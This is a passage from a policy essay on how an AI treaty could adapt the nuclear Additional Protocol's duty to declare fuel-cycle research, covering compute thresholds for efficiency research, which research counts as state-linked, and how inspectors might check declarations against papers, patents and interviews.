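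Comparisons between individual models are very noisy. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Treating that as a month of progress implies that efficiency improves about 244 million-fold (5¹²) a year. The statistical models can also be inaccurate, because they typically assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The Epoch AI essay cites an argument that this assumption could make one estimate of the rate as much as nine times too high.

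The high estimates also include gains that the small experiments leave out, such as better post-training and, in some cases, distillation. MIRI measures what it calls "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less computation. This rate is more relevant for a threshold, because a government will want to know when a capability no longer needs a conspicuous training run.

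The rate also matters for predicting whether AI could accelerate its own development. Tadepalli simulated whether AI systems doing AI research could keep progress accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the simulation's outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. The company-wide figures that Chan and colleagues propose would help measure that rate.

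### How a fixed threshold decays

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take C₀/gᵗ FLOP after t years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the figure in the illustrative clause for frontier training research.

| Gain per year | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 3 years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
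| 1.57× | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 10.2 years |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 2 years |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

The parties would have to divide the threshold by g every year to keep covering the same capability. An annual review could be enough if g were three, but if g were ten, the threshold would be badly out of date before the next review.

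The bottom row is hard to believe over three years, because it implies that someone could train today's frontier model in a couple of days on eight H100s. Gains also seem to be smaller for small training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, methods improved by a factor of 3,360 for a training run of about 10²² FLOP (2.1× a year), but only by about 20 for one of 10¹⁶ FLOP (1.3× a year). A threshold for large runs may therefore become outdated quickly even if hobbyists still can't train models with the same capability.

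### How much computation a new method takes

The best evidence on the resources needed to develop new methods is Barnett's study of 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barnett also examined the earlier models on which these two were based. He chose methods that the developers had used, or had cited as the inspiration for a change, regardless of how well known the original paper was.

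For each innovation, he estimated the computation used by every model trained for the paper that introduced it, and added up the results. He also recorded the speed of the hardware if the paper gave enough detail. The transformer, for example, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight of Nvidia's older P100 chips.

Scher noted that about half of the 36 innovations needed no more than eight H100s or roughly 10²¹ FLOP, about the amount of computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Eighteen used less total computation than that.

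An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so eight of them would need about 35 hours for 10²¹ FLOP at full speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of full speed is a more realistic assumption:

> 10²¹ ÷ (0.4 × 8 × 10¹⁵) = 312,500 seconds, or about 3.6 days

A small university group could do this in a week with eight chips. Over a year, those chips could perform about 10²³ FLOP, enough for a hundred such projects. Scher describes clusters of this size as "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

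Some of the 18 innovations that a limit of 10²¹ FLOP would miss still needed a lot of hardware. Nine of the 18 took a negligible amount of computation, mostly because they were ways to divide a calculation between chips or run it more efficiently. These methods leave the result of the calculation mathematically the same, so a short test is enough to show that they work, but the test may need many chips. Six of the 18 used more hardware than eight H100s, and the largest used the equivalent of about 480. Adding a hardware limit of eight H100s to the rule would therefore catch a third of the innovations that the FLOP limit misses.

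Barnett also found that the FLOP used rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations with negligible computation. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took more than 10²². If the trend continued, the median would reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

These figures show what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett expects that researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. But he could not count unpublished failed experiments, or later work to confirm that a method still helped at a larger scale. He also left out post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

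### Why methods need testing at scale

A small first experiment often doesn't show how much computation a method would save at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs with different amounts of computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the amount of computation typically used to train a notable model in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

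They attribute another factor of 3.7 to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are rules for balancing model size against the amount of training data. They estimate that these two innovations account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes they tested gave a small benefit that was about the same at any scale.

This evidence involves a very long extrapolation. According to the Epoch AI essay, the experiments with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget, so the exact factors could easily be wrong. The general point is more secure because it fits the practitioners' reports that Scher cites. The essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

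Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A team without enough chips for a large experiment would discard such a method. Similarly, training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

Requiring declarations only for experiments above a minimum size would therefore miss many first discoveries, but it could catch the larger tests that show which ones matter. By Barnett's figures for the two most important innovations, the transformer's first experiments would have fallen well below a limit of 10²¹ FLOP. The research behind the Chinchilla scaling laws took about 10²³ FLOP, because finding out how large models behave required training some.

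### Does a shortage of computation limit research?

A boundary based on large tests works only if researchers need those tests. If a team could choose the best methods from small experiments alone, it could go straight to a final training run, and the declaration would come too late to give much warning. Scher wrote in June 2026 that the extent to which computation limits frontier research was "not publicly established".

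The main statistical evidence supports opposite conclusions depending on how computation is counted. Whitfill and Wu (2025), whose results Tadepalli reports, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for computation, using an elasticity where zero means they cannot do so at all and a value well above one means they can do so easily. They got 2.58 when they counted all research computation. When they counted it in terms of frontier-scale experiments, which need more computation as models grow, they got −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. The first result implies that a company could make up for a shortage of chips by hiring more people, while the second implies that extra staff would be of little use without more chips.

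Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out the computation that experiments need, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The Epoch AI essay offers a guess that the limits are strong, but describes the evidence as shaky. It also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and suggests that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

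A boundary based on size may be weakest for research on data. Patel and Han mention AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by training models on different collections and testing them. If small models reliably show which data are best, those tests could stay below any practical limit.

### Where to draw the line

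A state could declare every project that aims to improve efficiency, only tests above a certain size, or only methods that a developer adopts in a large training run.

| Boundary | What it catches | Burden | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every project with the aim | Early work as well as large tests, if people report honestly | Very heavy, since it includes students and small companies | Very many, because most ideas fail or matter only for small models |
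| Tests above a set size | Promising methods, once someone pays to scale them up | Moderate, depending on the limit | Some, such as large tests of ordinary products |
| Adoption in a large run | Methods that reach the largest models | Light, because few developers are involved | Few |

Declaring every project would follow the nuclear clause most closely, since that clause has no minimum project size. But few people develop centrifuges, while tens of thousands attend the main AI conferences, and many of them work on something that could reduce computation. An inspectorate would receive many declarations of ideas that never worked. Declaring every project makes more sense inside companies that already train the largest models, where a successful idea could enter a large training run within months.

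Adoption is the easiest boundary to administer, because a developer has to decide which methods go into a large run. All 36 of Barnett's innovations influenced one of two important models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, but a rule that counted only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed both. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, or about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat that model with about a tenth of the chip time, although some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. An adoption rule with a compute threshold could therefore miss a developer because its methods were efficient.

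How many tests a rule would cover depends heavily on its compute limit. Of Barnett's 36 innovations, 18 took more than 10²¹ FLOP, 12 more than 10²² and seven more than 10²³. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent and runs at 40 percent of full speed, those amounts of compute cost about $1,700, $17,000 and $170,000. A limit of 10²¹ would include many student projects. A limit of 10²² would exclude most of them and would still have covered seven of the eight innovations from 2024. That seems a reasonable starting point, but Barnett added up all the experiments in each paper, so the rule would also have to apply to a project's total compute. Otherwise a team could divide its work into runs that each stayed below the limit.

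The rule should apply only to tests of a new or modified method. Otherwise, every company that trained a medium-sized model in the usual way would have to report it. Officials would still have to decide what counts as modified, and a list of standard methods that need no declaration would help.

These boundaries can be combined. The combination suggested for frontier training research already covers the main developers' own work and any outside method they adopt, so the only addition needed would be tests by others that use more than 10²² FLOP. That limit would need the same regular review as the threshold for covered models.

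Early discoveries outside the main companies would go undeclared for some time. The transformer paper appeared in June 2017. The first innovation on Barnett's list to take more than 10²² FLOP was a method for dividing large transformers between chips, published in September 2019. If all the transformer's early users had stayed below the limit until then, an inspectorate would have had to rely on published papers for more than two years to follow the most important efficiency gain of the decade.

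## When does research count as the state's?

Article 2.a.(i) covers fuel-cycle research only if the state funds it, specifically authorizes it or controls it, or if someone carries it out on the state's behalf. An AI clause that copied this wording would cover little of the research behind today's leading models, because private companies pay for most of that research and usually don't need government permission to do it.

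### What the treaty's terms mean

The IAEA's guidelines interpret the list broadly, to include any fuel-cycle research in which the state is involved, whether the state is pursuing its own interests or acting for someone else. Their examples of involvement are ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing. But the treaty's list doesn't include ownership, and research that a state "specifically" authorizes sounds narrower than research it licenses. A government that wanted to declare less could point to both differences.

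Funding is the easiest connection to establish, and the state need not pay for everything. In the Ruritanian specimens, private utilities and a government ministry jointly sponsor the university's reactor software, and Ruritania declares it as state-linked research. The funding can also be indirect. ONR counts grants from Britain's research councils, the public bodies that fund much of the country's academic science, and work paid for by government-owned organisations such as the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which cleans up old nuclear sites.

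ONR also treats work funded by Urenco or the European Commission as government work. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, and two German utilities own the rest, so ONR evidently doesn't require a majority shareholding. The Commission is a stranger inclusion, because it is not part of the British government and Britain has left the EU. ONR does not give a reason. The entry may reflect Britain's contributions to EU research programmes, or it may be left over from when Euratom, the EU's nuclear body, was a party to Britain's safeguards agreement.

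Control depends on who runs the work. Ruritania's laser enrichment project is privately funded, but a government laboratory carries it out, so it counts as the state's. Research "on behalf of" the state includes work by contractors, such as the Tehran company that developed P-2 rotors for Iran's atomic energy organisation. That company's work would have counted even if it had agreed to be paid only on success and had never been paid.

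Authorization is harder to define. On a narrow reading, an official must have approved the particular project. ONR says that authorization can be indirect, as with any relevant work on a nuclear site that it licenses. On that view, a private company that uses its own money to test a reactor component on its own licensed site is doing state-linked research, even if no official has looked at the project.

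The clause also applies to research "anywhere". Ruritania declares a comparison of nuclear waste strategies that takes place in Uratopia, another imaginary country, because specialists from a Ruritanian government agency take part.

Whether research counts as the state's depends on the project, so one university can do both state-linked and private research. For example, the University of Ruritania's reactor software is state-linked, but Ruritania declares a reprocessing design study by the university's chemical engineers as private research.

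Article 2.b.(i) covers private research inside the country on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste processing. It requires the state only to make "every reasonable effort" to report this research because, as the IAEA explains, some of the information may be out of the state's reach. A link to the state makes the duty firmer in these three fields. Research in the other four fields has to be declared only if it has such a link. *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008), a Bureau of Industry and Security bulletin for American companies and universities, follows the same division. Under the rules it describes, an American company that designs a new enrichment centrifuge with its own money must report the work, but one that designs a new reactor with its own money does not have to.

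### Who pays for AI research

Published figures for public and private spending on AI research can't be cleanly compared because they count different things. Most of the figures in the table come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a university institute's annual survey. The federal research budget comes from NSTC's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House council's report to Congress. The Chinese figure comes from The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

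| Measure | Amount | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI research, requested for fiscal 2026 | $2.8 billion | A request, which may differ from what agencies spend |
| US federal AI grants and contracts, 2024 | About $5.9 billion | Includes purchases of AI systems |
| Public AI contracts in Europe, 2013–2024 | $3.7 billion, of which Britain $1.6 billion | Leaves out grants, and often records the maximum value of a contract |
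| US private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Covers everything investors' money pays for, including computers and marketing |
| Chinese private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4 billion | Leaves out much of the state's investment |

The gap in the United States is so wide that these problems hardly matter. Even if only a tenth of the private investment went to research, that would be about $29 billion, ten times the federal request. The private figure also omits research that companies such as Google pay for out of their own revenue.

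Stanford HAI lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies developed 87, companies and universities developed five together, and a university developed one alone. A test based on state funding would therefore miss most of the work at the frontier.

Much of the public money also goes to work that an AI clause would probably exempt. The US health department and the National Science Foundation each provided roughly 40 percent of federal AI grants by 2024, and the health grants presumably went mostly to medical uses. The Defense Department provided 74 percent of the money in other AI agreements that year, but some of it probably went to finished products.

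NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, already separates projects mainly about AI from those mainly about another subject but with some AI in them. Officials who had to find the relevant projects could start with that division.

### The main government programmes

The United States describes its AI research as a complement to industry research. The National Science and Technology Council lists aims that include better learning, planning and reasoning, and making AI "more efficient and robust". Some of this is algorithmic-efficiency research with a clear link to the state. The National Science Foundation planned to support both fundamental and translational AI research in 2026. An exemption for basic science would exclude much of the fundamental research, but translational research, which turns results into something usable, could be declarable.

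The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and the Department of Energy leads it. The White House has since pledged $5 billion for AI in science, including grants, datasets and research facilities, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reported that the White House had also proposed $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. A model that predicts the properties of new materials would be exempt under the illustrative clause, which leaves out scientific applications. The computers might not be exempt, since researchers could also use them to develop general training methods.

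By 2025, China had 85 state-backed AI supercomputers, more than any other country or region in Stanford HAI's count. Europe and Central Asia had 44, and North America had 41. The Chinese state also invests through "guidance funds", which combine government and private money to buy shares in industries it wants to promote, so Stanford HAI thinks private investment figures probably understate China's spending on AI. State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory train their own models.

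The EU's largest contribution is probably computing power. EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and participating countries, accounts for much of the growth in Europe's public supercomputers, and researchers and companies can apply to use them. The EU also gives grants, often to teams from several countries, which makes it unclear who should declare the work. The IAEA notes that a regional system may be a party to an Additional Protocol, so an AI treaty could make the EU responsible. Alternatively, each country could count the EU's money as its own, as ONR's treatment of Commission money suggests. A project with teams in five countries would then appear in five declarations, but this would do little harm if they all used the same project number.

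Britain funds university research through its research councils and gives researchers time on public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. Its AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so all the institute's own research would count as the state's. But much of that research only measures how models behave, so it would be exempt.

### Six examples

The table applies the four terms to AI. A project that passes must still fit the definition of declarable research.

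| Example | Closest term | Does the research count as the state's? |
|---|---|---|
| Government grant to a university | Funded | Yes |
| Free time on a public supercomputer | Funded, or controlled | Probably |
| Defence contract with an AI company | On behalf of the state, and funded | Yes for work under the contract, no for the company's other research |
| State-owned investor with a small stake | Funded, or controlled | Unclear |
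| Private laboratory that lets a government test its models | None | No |
| Developer that needs a licence | Specifically authorized | Yes on the IAEA's reading, but a state could disagree |

Free computer time is funding in kind. Ruritania's laser project also suggests that private money doesn't remove the state's link to research that depends on a government laboratory. If a company pays the normal commercial price for time on a public computer, the state is closer to being a supplier and its link to the research is much weaker.

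In mid-2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. Research to adapt a model for the department would be research on its behalf, but a company's work on its next general model would not be, even if profits from the contract paid for it. Even so, the United States would probably leave the defence work out of a declaration, as it can under its Additional Protocol. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that the Commerce Department's rules on declaring nuclear research do not apply to locations belonging to the Defense, Energy and State departments or the CIA. Any declarations from those locations must therefore be made another way.

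State-owned investors are a difficult case because the Protocol covers state-funded research carried out "anywhere". MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, invested in OpenAI in 2024. If any state investment counted as funding, the United Arab Emirates would have to declare OpenAI's research, about which it may know very little. ONR's treatment of Urenco is weak support for that result, because the British, Dutch and German governments supervise Urenco jointly under a treaty, and an investor with a few percent of an AI company has no comparable power. An AI clause could require either that the state's money pays for a particular project or that the state can direct the company's research.

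Tax relief needs a rule as well. The United States, Britain and China all reduce the taxes of companies that spend money on research. If this relief counted as state funding, almost every AI company's research would be the state's. A state chooses which projects receive grants, but usually gives tax relief to any company that meets the conditions, so it seems reasonable not to count tax relief as funding.

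A laboratory that volunteers its models for government testing falls outside all four terms. The government sees a model that already exists, and the laboratory can refuse to take part or ignore the results. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so it doesn't change this.

Requiring a state link also causes a problem when methods move from a university to a company. Suppose a public grant pays for a new optimizer, and a private developer then tests it for a covered model (one above the illustrative clause's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP). The state would have to declare the university's part once the developer adopted the method. The developer's large-scale tests would show whether the method worked, which is when it would become important, but the state would not have to declare them because they would be private research.

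### Should a licence count?

Licensing could fill most of this gap. Suppose a country required a licence to train any model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The IAEA treats licensing as a form of state involvement, so the developer's research for that model would count as the state's even if the government had paid for none of it. The word "anywhere" would extend this to the developer's laboratories abroad, if the licence covered their work.

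There is a practical argument for this reading. A government that licenses a developer can require it to describe its research as a condition of the licence, so the government can be confident that its own declaration is reasonably complete. The IAEA asks for less information about private research partly because governments may not have it, but a licensing authority would have it.

The argument against it rests on the word "specifically". A licence to train one named model is a decision about a particular piece of work, so there is a fairly good case that the government also authorized the research that feeds into that model. Under a general licence to operate as an AI developer, though, it would be odd to say that an official had specifically authorized an experiment that nobody in the government had heard of. ONR does say something close to this about licensed nuclear sites, but those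 licences cover a defined place where the regulator already supervises what happens, whereas an AI company's researchers can work from anywhere with an internet connection.

A bigger difficulty is that each country's laws would determine what the treaty covered there. If companies in two countries did the same research on the same scale, and one country required a licence while the other asked its company to accept voluntary tests, only the first country would have to declare the research. The second could keep its declaration short by never passing a licensing law, and the first could shorten its own by repealing the licence requirement or replacing it with a duty to notify. Companies that didn't want an international body to know about their research would have another reason to lobby against licensing. A treaty meant to make AI development more visible could therefore discourage laws that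 would help achieve that.

The same weakness exists in the nuclear clause, but it causes less trouble there. Countries with nuclear industries generally license their nuclear sites, so a rule based on site licences has a broadly similar effect in each. The rule is also less important, because Article 2.b.(i) covers the most sensitive private research and the Protocol doesn't require states to declare the rest.

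A licensing test would currently cover very little AI research. The EU and California impose duties on developers but do not require them to get permission for research. China requires many companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer a generative AI service to the public, but those rules exempt developers who do not offer their systems to the public. An official who approves a chatbot for release has not authorized the research that produced it, at least in any ordinary sense of "authorized".

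### Different political systems

The terms would also affect the two most important countries differently. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025. If the test covered only funding and formal control, the United States could leave most of the research behind its models undeclared, because its leading developers are private companies. China would probably have to declare a larger share, because its government wholly or partly owns more of the institutions and computers involved.

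A broad reading of "controlled" would widen the difference. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. One director cannot outvote the other two, but few Chinese companies would ignore a clear government instruction, whoever sat on the board. If that kind of influence counts as control, practically all Chinese AI research is the state's. The American government can also put heavy pressure on a company through contracts, export controls or threats of regulation, but the company can sue and sometimes win.

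Chinese negotiators would have good reason to reject such a reading, because it would require China to declare what Alibaba does and let the United States say nothing about OpenAI. China could instead accept the narrow test and then describe its companies as private. Outsiders would find that hard to dispute, since guidance funds mix public and private money and local governments run many of them. A treaty would need to count money from provinces and cities as state funding, along with money from the central government, and the same rule would cover grants from American states.

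The nuclear clause imposes unequal duties, but states without nuclear weapons accepted them as part of a larger arrangement that already treated the nuclear powers differently. The United States and China would negotiate an AI treaty as rivals of roughly equal standing, and neither would likely accept a clause that revealed much more of its own research than of the other's.

The simplest remedy is to drop the state link for the main developers. Every country would have to declare the listed research of any company with a covered model, regardless of who paid for the research or what licence the company held. Article 2.b.(i) is a partial precedent, because it includes private research in the fields that matter most for weapons. An AI version would need firmer wording than "every reasonable effort", which suits a government looking for a few unknown laboratories. Governments know who their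 largest AI developers are and can pass laws requiring them to report. For everyone else, the state link could stay, defined by a short list: a grant, free computer time, a research contract, majority ownership or a licence for the particular work.

Basing the duty to declare research on the size of a company's models would remove most of the inequality between political systems. It would also require a domestic reporting law from the start, which Canada did without for about 25 years. The law would apply to only a few AI companies, but they have more money and political influence than most nuclear researchers, and they would be reporting work whose commercial value depends on secrecy.

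## Could declared AI research be checked against publications, patents and collaborations?

Public records could help an inspectorate find published AI research that no state has declared. They would help much less with the research that matters most, because the leading developers publish little about how they train their best models.

Scher writes that the IAEA's practice of collecting and analysing scientific literature "can cleanly adapt to monitoring public AI research". But he is discussing how intelligence agencies might find unknown projects during a halt to AI development, and he expects public sources to reveal people who openly defy a ban and publish their results, perhaps for ideological reasons. A paper on a better way to train frontier models would itself be evidence of a violation under a ban, but if such research only had to be declared, the paper would be lawful and an analyst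 would have to work out whether it matched an entry in a declaration.

Collecting publications would probably work for AI with little change, since AI papers name their authors and institutions just as nuclear papers do. Interpreting the papers is harder. Analysts can use the IAEA's Physical Model to judge whether an unusual alloy suggests enrichment, but AI research has few such signs, and nobody appears to have written an equivalent guide.

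### What the leading laboratories publish

Companies still publish a lot. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 1,425 papers on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) to 163 companies and 4,851 to 611 academic institutions. Google and Microsoft each have more of these papers than any university. A few companies produce a good deal of industry's published work, so an inspectorate could follow that much by watching only those companies.

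But industry's share of the literature has fallen. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded less than 2 percent of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11 percent in 2020, but that the share has since dropped by 14 percent, presumably of its 2020 level. Some of the decline reflects growth outside industry. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), Google and other technology companies lead the early rankings for papers on language models, while universities such as Tsinghua and Zhejiang lead by 2024.

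What companies publish matters more than how many papers they publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that companies may now submit mostly academic-style work, with code and data that no longer give them a competitive edge. If so, the public record has the least information about the research that a declaration should cover.

Companies' publication rules fit that explanation. Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to a press report quoted on Slashdot. One of its researchers said in the report that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepMind blocks some papers altogether, including those with sensitive information about its Gemini models. Meta's research laboratory FAIR must now put its work through additional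 review before publication, as Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* says some staff think the review limits their scientific freedom. An analyst can read the dated list of papers on Google DeepMind's website but cannot tell from it what the company has withheld.

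Even without an embargo, published research lags behind the newest AI models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate AI models. In early 2026, these papers most often tested GPT-4o and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2024 and 2023. Developers also work on a model for some time before releasing it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4.

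A six-month embargo would matter less if an AI treaty copied the nuclear timetable, under which a project can begin more than 16 months before the state must declare it. A paper could then easily appear before the declaration was due, so an analyst who found an undeclared project in print would first have to check whether the deadline had passed.

Companies disclose even less about how they train particular models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the industry is withholding key information, and its 2026 index found that the most advanced models were the least transparent, according to News' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a partial exception by releasing figures on the company's progress in pre-training. *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve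 Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, describes the essay that contained them. An inspectorate could use such figures as a rough check, questioning any company that reported large gains but declared almost no pre-training research.

### Maps of AI research, and their errors

An inspectorate could borrow the methods academics have used for years to map AI research from public records. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* sorts papers by country, organisation, international co-authorship and sponsor. The sponsor is especially useful if the duty to declare depends on a link to the state, since many papers acknowledge the grants that funded them.

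These maps depend on matching names correctly. Some of the studies listed in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) match names that are spelled similarly. One of them, covering 115,234 papers and 220,232 authors, used Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. This method can handle misspellings, but it doesn't show whether two similar names belong to the same institution. York University in Toronto and the University of York in England, for example, are different institutions.

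*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extracts affiliations directly from conference papers. It credits Microsoft Research Asia with 612 papers, the rest of Microsoft with 407 and Google with only 57, although Google is one of the two leaders in the count of foundation-model papers. Both studies could be right, because they cover different papers, but an inspectorate would look in different places depending on which it used. Listing Microsoft Research Asia separately is useful because a declaration has to give a location, and the group's main laboratory is in Beijing. Most maps of research identify only the institution.

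The number of papers is also a problem. Will Knight of WIRED used OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, to analyse 5,290 papers from NeurIPS, a major AI conference. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5 percent of them as undeclared frontier research, analysts would have about 265 false alarms from one conference.

In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Knight found that 141 papers (2.7 percent) involved collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 percent) in 2024. The two countries that matter most for AI therefore have few joint papers that an analyst could use to compare their declarations.

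Political tension could reduce the number further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced international collaboration through 1.4 million publications and describe a peak between 2017 and 2021, followed by a period of "strategic bifurcation" since 2022. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), NeurIPS caused an uproar among researchers in March 2026 when it announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions. Such rules would also push some Chinese research into journals and conferences that American analysts follow less closely.

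### What a public record could contradict

The table lists the main kinds of record, the part of a declaration each could call into question, and an innocent explanation an analyst should consider first.

| Record | What it could contradict | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Paper from an undeclared group | The claim that the list of projects is complete | The research is basic, or too small to declare |
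| Patent application with an early date | The date when a project began | The patent covers an older idea that the project uses |
| Co-authors at an undeclared address | The list of locations | An author was visiting or has changed jobs |
| Public code that keeps changing | A statement that the project has ended | Students or volunteers maintain it |
| List of contributors to a model | The claim that an organisation took no part | Its staff gave advice or supplied data |
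| Researchers who stop publishing | The claim that a group does only basic research | Their employer changed its rules |

Patents are useful mainly for dates. A filing date shows that an idea existed by then, even if the application became public much later. There are many patents to search. One study listed in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* analysed 302,934 patents on language processing and found that the United States led among companies and China among universities. But patents probably cover training methods poorly, because secrecy often protects a method better. To get a patent, a company must publish the method, and it would then struggle to tell whether a rival was using it internally.

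A halt in publication is weaker evidence in AI than it was when Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Open publication was normal in his field, whereas when an AI company tightens its publication rules, all its researchers publish less, whatever they are working on. A halt would be more informative if it came from a university group that had published steadily on one subject, especially if its members later turned up at the same employer. Analysts already track researchers' careers for other reasons. For example, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) examines where leading scientists from China went on to work.

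### A paper from an undeclared address

Suppose Ruritania has joined an AI treaty with the rules suggested in earlier sections. It declares that its one frontier developer does pre-training research at a site in the capital. An analyst then finds a paper on a new optimizer. Three of its authors work at a university and two at the developer, but those two give an undeclared address in a port city. The paper acknowledges a government grant and reports that the largest experiment used 64 H100s for two weeks.

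The analyst can estimate the size of that experiment, assuming that the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed:

> 64 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 1,209,600 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP

This is above the suggested limit of 10²² FLOP for tests outside the main developers. If the work belongs to the university, the grant links it to the state and its size makes it declarable. If it belongs to the developer, it is declarable at any size unless the company can show it is unrelated to a covered model. Either way, Ruritania should probably have declared it.

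The declaration may already include the work under a broader heading, such as "reducing the cost of pre-training", and be missing only the address. An address in an AI paper is also weaker evidence than one in a nuclear paper, because it shows where the author works but not where the chips are. A centrifuge team has to be near its test stand, but an AI researcher can run experiments on computers in another country.

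The analyst could therefore ask Ruritania which declared project includes the paper's experiments, where the staff and computers were, and who approved the computing time. Ruritania might reply that the developer had opened an office in the port city without telling the ministry, and add the location to its declaration. It might instead call the paper basic research that nobody planned to use. The analyst could not disprove this from the paper, but could later test it by checking whether the developer's next model used the optimizer, which would require access to the company's records or code.

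### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher's catalogue includes many ways to get such access. He designed it for a regime that bans some research, and he sorted the mechanisms by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Auditors, code review, records on request, tests of AI models |
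| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what people ask AI models to do |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Limits on the spread of algorithms and of AI systems that can do AI research |

Scher says that five of the 28, including all three in the last group, are not verification in the usual sense. They make violations less likely without showing whether anyone has complied. Several of the others could be used to check a research declaration, even if no research were banned.

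### Asking people

Interviews can reveal the purpose of the work, which public records usually omit. An inspector could ask an engineer what she is working on, when she started and which model it is for, then compare her answers with the declaration and with what her colleagues say. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims.

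The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly allows inspectors to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher and colleagues also cite the Additional Protocol as a precedent, but interviews are not on its list of permitted activities, so the chemical treaty is the better model. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee her interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect her from foreign inspectors, but she might speak less freely with an official in the room.

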